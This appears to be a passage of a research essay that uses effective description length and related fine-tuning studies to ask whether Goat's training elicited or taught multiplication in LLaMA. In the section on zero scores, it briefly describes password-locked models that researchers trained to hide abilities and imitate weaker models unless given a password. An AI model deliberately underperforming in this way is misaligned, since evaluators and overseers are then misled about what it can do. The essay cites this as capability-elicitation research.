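EDL = (ℓ_1 − L) + (ℓ_2 − L) + … + (ℓ_n − L)

Here ℓ_i is the loss on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the finished model's average loss on unseen examples of the same kind.

Donoway and colleagues explain the formula by imagining a message. Two people have identical copies of the untrained model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers. She sends them one at a time, in a code that uses fewer bits when the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. After each answer, both people train their copies on it, so the copies stay identical. The losses ℓ_i add up to the length of the whole message. Encoding the answers to new questions with the finished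 model would still take L per answer, so subtracting L for each example leaves the part of the message that the model has learned and can apply to other questions. If the answers were random, each new one would take as many bits as the last, and the EDL would be about zero however well the model memorised them.

Suppose a model trains once on 10,000 examples, and its loss falls linearly from 10 nats to 0. A loss of 10 nats is what a model would get by guessing a four- or five-digit number at random. The average loss is 5 nats and the final test loss is 0, so the EDL is 10,000 × 5 = 50,000 nats, or about 72,000 bits.

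Now suppose another model also starts at 10 nats but reaches 0 after only 100 examples and stays there. Its EDL is 100 × 5 = 500 nats, or about 720 bits. Both models started and ended with the same loss, but the faster one absorbed a hundredth of the information, probably because it already had most of the skill.

### How elicitation and teaching differ in EDL

Elicitation can take very little information because training only has to select which of the model's existing skills to use. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses to "What is 2 + 2?". If a model can already produce all three, one example may be enough to show which kind of answer to give.

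Teaching can start slowly when a task has many parts. Imagine that a model must learn K separate facts, such as the 100 products of two single digits, and that each training example contains one fact picked at random. Learning a fact lowers the loss on problems that use it by an amount Δ. After a few examples, most test problems still involve facts that the model hasn't seen, so its test loss is still high. Donoway and colleagues derive the expected EDL per example for this case:

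EDL / n ≈ Δ × (K / n) × [1 − (1 + n/K) × e^(−n/K)]

With 100 facts, the formula gives these values:

| Training examples | EDL per example |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05Δ |
| 179 | 0.30Δ |
| 1,000 | 0.10Δ |

The EDL per example rises until the dataset has about 1.8 examples for each fact, then falls as more examples repeat facts the model already knows. In elicitation, it falls from the start. Real learning is less regular, and the answer format can distort the pattern because a model learns the format early whether or not it can do the task. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend scoring only the answer tokens.

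They also report that an adapter, such as LoRA's added matrices, starts to do worse than full fine-tuning once the EDL passes a certain number of bits per trained parameter. This limit is about 0.01 to 0.1 bits for elicitation and more than 1 bit for teaching. Spread over Goat's 67 million parameters, the 72,000 bits in the example above would come to 0.001 bits each. That is below both limits, so they can't be used to tell whether Goat's training was elicitation or teaching.

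They tested Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models, along with TinyStories-1B, on tasks that included arithmetic. In one experiment, they first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written with an operator sign. A related task that had needed teaching then needed only elicitation, and the information thresholds fell by a factor of about 10 to 100. This is evidence that EDL responds to what a model has already learned about multiplication.

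### Calculating EDL for Goat

Goat suits this measure well because its training was a single pass through the data. The calculation would need three things:

- the loss on each of the roughly 7,800 batches, measured before the update
- the number of scored tokens in each batch, because training programs usually record an average per token and EDL needs the total
- the finished model's loss on new problems from the same script

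Liu and Low released the model, the dataset and the script, so anyone can measure the last of these quantities. Getting the losses during training would require a new run, unless Liu and Low kept their training log.

The raw log would also need some correction. During training, Liu and Low randomly switched off 5% of the inputs to the LoRA matrices (dropout), which makes the recorded loss slightly higher than the model's real loss. To isolate multiplication, one would leave out the other operations and score only the digits that the model has to work out. A lower learning rate can also raise the EDL on the same data, because the model learns more slowly.

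A single total isn't enough to tell whether fine-tuning elicited a skill LLaMA already had or taught it a new one. That would require training on datasets of several sizes and checking whether the EDL per example rises before it falls. Repeating the runs from random weights would show how much information a model with no prior training has to learn from the same exercises.

We can estimate an upper limit for addition. Liu and Low's run on 100,000 eight-digit additions produced answers of at most nine digits. Random guessing gives a loss of 3.3 bits per digit, or about 30 bits per answer. Even if the model had guessed at random throughout the run, the total would have been only about 3 million bits, or 0.045 bits per trained parameter if the run used Goat's usual LoRA settings. The real figure is probably much lower, since the model was learning during the run.

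### How much a small adapter can hold

Goat's training changed the equivalent of only 1% of LLaMA's parameters, but that doesn't mean the model learned little. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how much information an adapter can store by training LoRA adapters on frozen models to memorise sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained exactly 704 bits, and no pattern connected the sequences, so any reduction in the bits needed to encode one had to come from memorisation.

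The adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per trained parameter on a very small model. Goat's adapter changes only attention layers, and adapters of this kind stored less than others, with 2.0 bits per parameter on the small model and 0.53 on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where training was much shorter. At these rates, Goat's adapter could hold between 36 million and 136 million bits. A 12-digit answer takes about 40 bits, so even the lower figure would be enough for about 900,000 answers, nearly as many as there are examples in Goat's training set. The estimate is rough because Tan and colleagues tested no model as large as LLaMA-7B, but 67 million parameters leave plenty of room for learning something new.

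An adapter can store this much even if the frozen model was never pretrained. At first, an adapter on a model with random weights stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, compared with 2.80 on a pretrained model of the same design. The random model's outputs were so weak that it couldn't give any token a probability above about 2%. When Tan and colleagues added a trained number to scale up the output, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, more than the adapter on the pretrained model stored with the same change.

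So we can't infer that an adapter draws on knowledge in the frozen weights just because it is small. Memorising random tokens is very different from calculating, but Tan and colleagues also cite Hazan and colleagues (2026), who found that on ordinary tasks, LoRA on networks with frozen random weights recovered most of the accuracy of full training.

### How little training elicitation can take

Elicitation studies have achieved large improvements by training far fewer parameters than Goat did. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. Goat trained thousands of times as many. The elicitation paper's abstract mentions a range of task formats and domains but doesn't name arithmetic.

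*Bits That Count* (2026), which includes arithmetic among its tasks, uses EDL to compare elicitation with teaching. It reports that a few bits from a single example can often produce a large share of a model's best performance, but only if the model already has the skill. Teaching a model a new skill to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information.

The effect of a small training set also depends on model size. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that training on just 29 fully worked solutions, written by the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, brought out much of the reasoning ability of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The 7-billion and 1.5-billion-parameter versions improved only slightly or got worse. The tests covered mathematical and logical reasoning, not bare multiplication, but the results suggest that a model of LLaMA-7B's size may gain little from so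 few examples.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report the smallest count in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. They raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's accuracy on GSM8K's word problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning on written solutions, as Liu and Low did for Goat, reached 83% with 13 parameters and worked best with at least a million, which is still far fewer than Goat's 67 million.

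Some of the improvement may have had little to do with mathematics, because the starting score of 76% may partly reflect how the model presented its answers. In a different evaluation in the same paper, the model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training and 91.8% after training 13 parameters. Morris and colleagues also note that the pretraining data for Qwen models may have included similar problems.

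Tan and colleagues report a clearer case in arithmetic. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 2,000 three-digit additions, training 2.2 million parameters over three passes. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 77% to between 93.5% and 96%. They estimated that the adapter had stored only about 193 bits about the 2,000 training additions, or a tenth of a bit per example, by comparing its loss on them with its loss on unseen ones. The model could already add, and fine-tuning mostly corrected its remaining errors and the format of its answers.

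Goat used 500 times as many examples as this and about 30 times as many parameters. The tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so the ratios mean little by themselves. But where tiny amounts of training clearly worked, as here, the model could already do most of the task.

### Whether Goat needed so much

Goat's figures are only upper limits on how much data LLaMA needed, so their size can't rule out elicitation. Later fine-tunes of other models used fewer examples. The smallest set that came close to producing reliable multiplication was Zhang-Li and colleagues' 5,000 problems, which is still about 170 times as large as a set of 29.

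The number of parameters can also overstate what a skill needs. In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) trained LoRA adapters and compressed them to find the smallest file that kept 90% of the improvement in loss. In a separate experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on maths questions that each had the right final answer but the working from a different question. The model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 77.6% to 23.7%, then rose to 82.9% after they heavily compressed the adapter.

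The mismatched working can't have taught the model how to solve the problems, so the gain over the original model probably came from drawing out skill it already had. Most of what the adapter stored was unnecessary for the task or harmful to it. Compressing Goat's adapter in the same way would show how much of it multiplication needs.

To show that a file was small because of LLaMA's earlier knowledge, one would have to compare it with the file needed by a model without that knowledge. David and colleagues found that the same datasets took different amounts of information on different base models, and that even the ranking of the datasets by amount changed. This makes sense if fine-tuning adds only what a particular model lacks.

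### Learning multiplication without pretraining

The argument for reuse depends on the assumption that a model without any existing skill would have needed much more training than Goat did. MathGLM seems to support this, since it had no pretraining and was trained on 50 million records, but it also had to answer each multiplication directly. Its larger dataset therefore doesn't show how much Goat's pretraining reduced the training it needed.

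Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues provide a closer comparison in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025). They trained GPT-2 models from random weights on 808,000 multiplication problems, with either two 4-digit, two 5-digit or two 7-digit numbers. When every example showed the steps of long multiplication, the models quickly learned to answer correctly.

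This was somewhat easier than Goat's task. Each model learned only one length of problem, with the digits reversed, and went through the data several times. Even so, the number of distinct examples is close to the one million used to train Goat, only some of which were multiplications. Bai and colleagues' two-layer model, also trained from random weights, learned to multiply two four-digit numbers from 80,800 examples.

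A million worked examples can therefore be enough to teach long multiplication to a model that starts with no skill. This is the strongest reason not to treat the size of Goat's training set as a sign of reuse. LLaMA may still have learned faster than a randomly initialised model, as the studies of addition at different stages of pretraining suggest, but the size of Goat's training set doesn't show how much faster.

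### What the written steps taught

Goat's training answers spell out the whole method of multiplication. These worked examples may have taught LLaMA the procedure, or only brought out a method it had already learned in pretraining.

One way to test whether LLaMA was reusing an existing skill would be to teach it an unfamiliar method with steps of the same length and difficulty. If it learned the familiar method from far fewer examples, it probably already knew that method. Another test would be to prevent fine-tuning from adding anything new. A LessWrong post, *exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, describes a technique that breaks a model into components and lets training only strengthen, weaken or reverse them. If LLaMA could learn Goat's exercises under that restriction, this would be direct evidence that it was reusing what it already had.

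Even if LLaMA learned the procedure from the steps, it could have carried them out with skills it already had. In that case, the fine-tuning data would have taught it only what is in the top row of the table near the start of this section, and it would have learned the other two rows in pretraining.

Goat's accuracy falls on additions longer than those in training, which also suggests that LLaMA did not already have a complete procedure before fine-tuning, since a general method should keep working on longer numbers. This evidence is limited because LLaMA may have had a general method but made errors tracking the digits of long numbers, or fine-tuning may have narrowed a broader skill. We also can't infer much about multiplication from a result for addition.

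### Why a score of zero doesn't prove absence

Some models score zero on tasks they can do, so a zero score before fine-tuning doesn't prove that fine-tuning taught the skill. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models that researchers trained to hide some of their abilities. Such a model imitates a much weaker one unless the prompt contains a password, so an ordinary test would badly underestimate its abilities.

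Tsilivis and colleagues found that something similar can happen unintentionally with multiplication. In some of their GPT-2 experiments, only 10% or 25% of the training examples included intermediate steps, and the rest gave just the answer. The trained models scored close to 0% with greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. This led them to answer directly, as most of their training examples did, but they couldn't multiply without the intermediate steps.

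When the program instead picked tokens at random according to their probabilities, accuracy in some runs jumped to about the share of training examples that had included working, so a model trained with 25% scored about 25%. These models had learned long multiplication and carried it out correctly whenever they started writing the working, but they didn't start often enough for the usual test to detect it.

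Tsilivis and colleagues then switched to reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers. A blind guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is right about once in ten billion tries, so nearly all the rewarded answers included intermediate steps. Training made answers with these steps more common, and accuracy on the usual test rose quickly from about 0% to 100%.

They analysed the same process mathematically for a simpler task, finding the parity of a string of bits. A direct guess is right half the time, so reinforcement learning favours answers with working less strongly. If a fraction p of the model's answers include working, one round of training raises it to 2p / (1 + p). Starting from 10%, the fraction grows to 18%, 31% and then 47%. Once it passes a third, the model writes out its working even when the program always picks the most likely token, and it gets every answer right.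 Three rounds therefore take the model from chance to perfect accuracy, even though it learns nothing new about how to do the task.

Reinforcement learning failed in the hardest case, 7-digit by 7-digit multiplication where only 10% of the examples showed working. None of the three models had learned to multiply from the worked examples before reinforcement learning began, so there were no correct answers to reward.

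A low score for LLaMA before Goat's fine-tuning would therefore not prove that it couldn't multiply. A better test would be to sample many answers from the original LLaMA, with a few worked examples in the prompt, and check each line of working separately. Frequent correct partial products and sums would show that LLaMA could already do the individual steps, and an occasional complete correct solution would suggest that it could already combine them.
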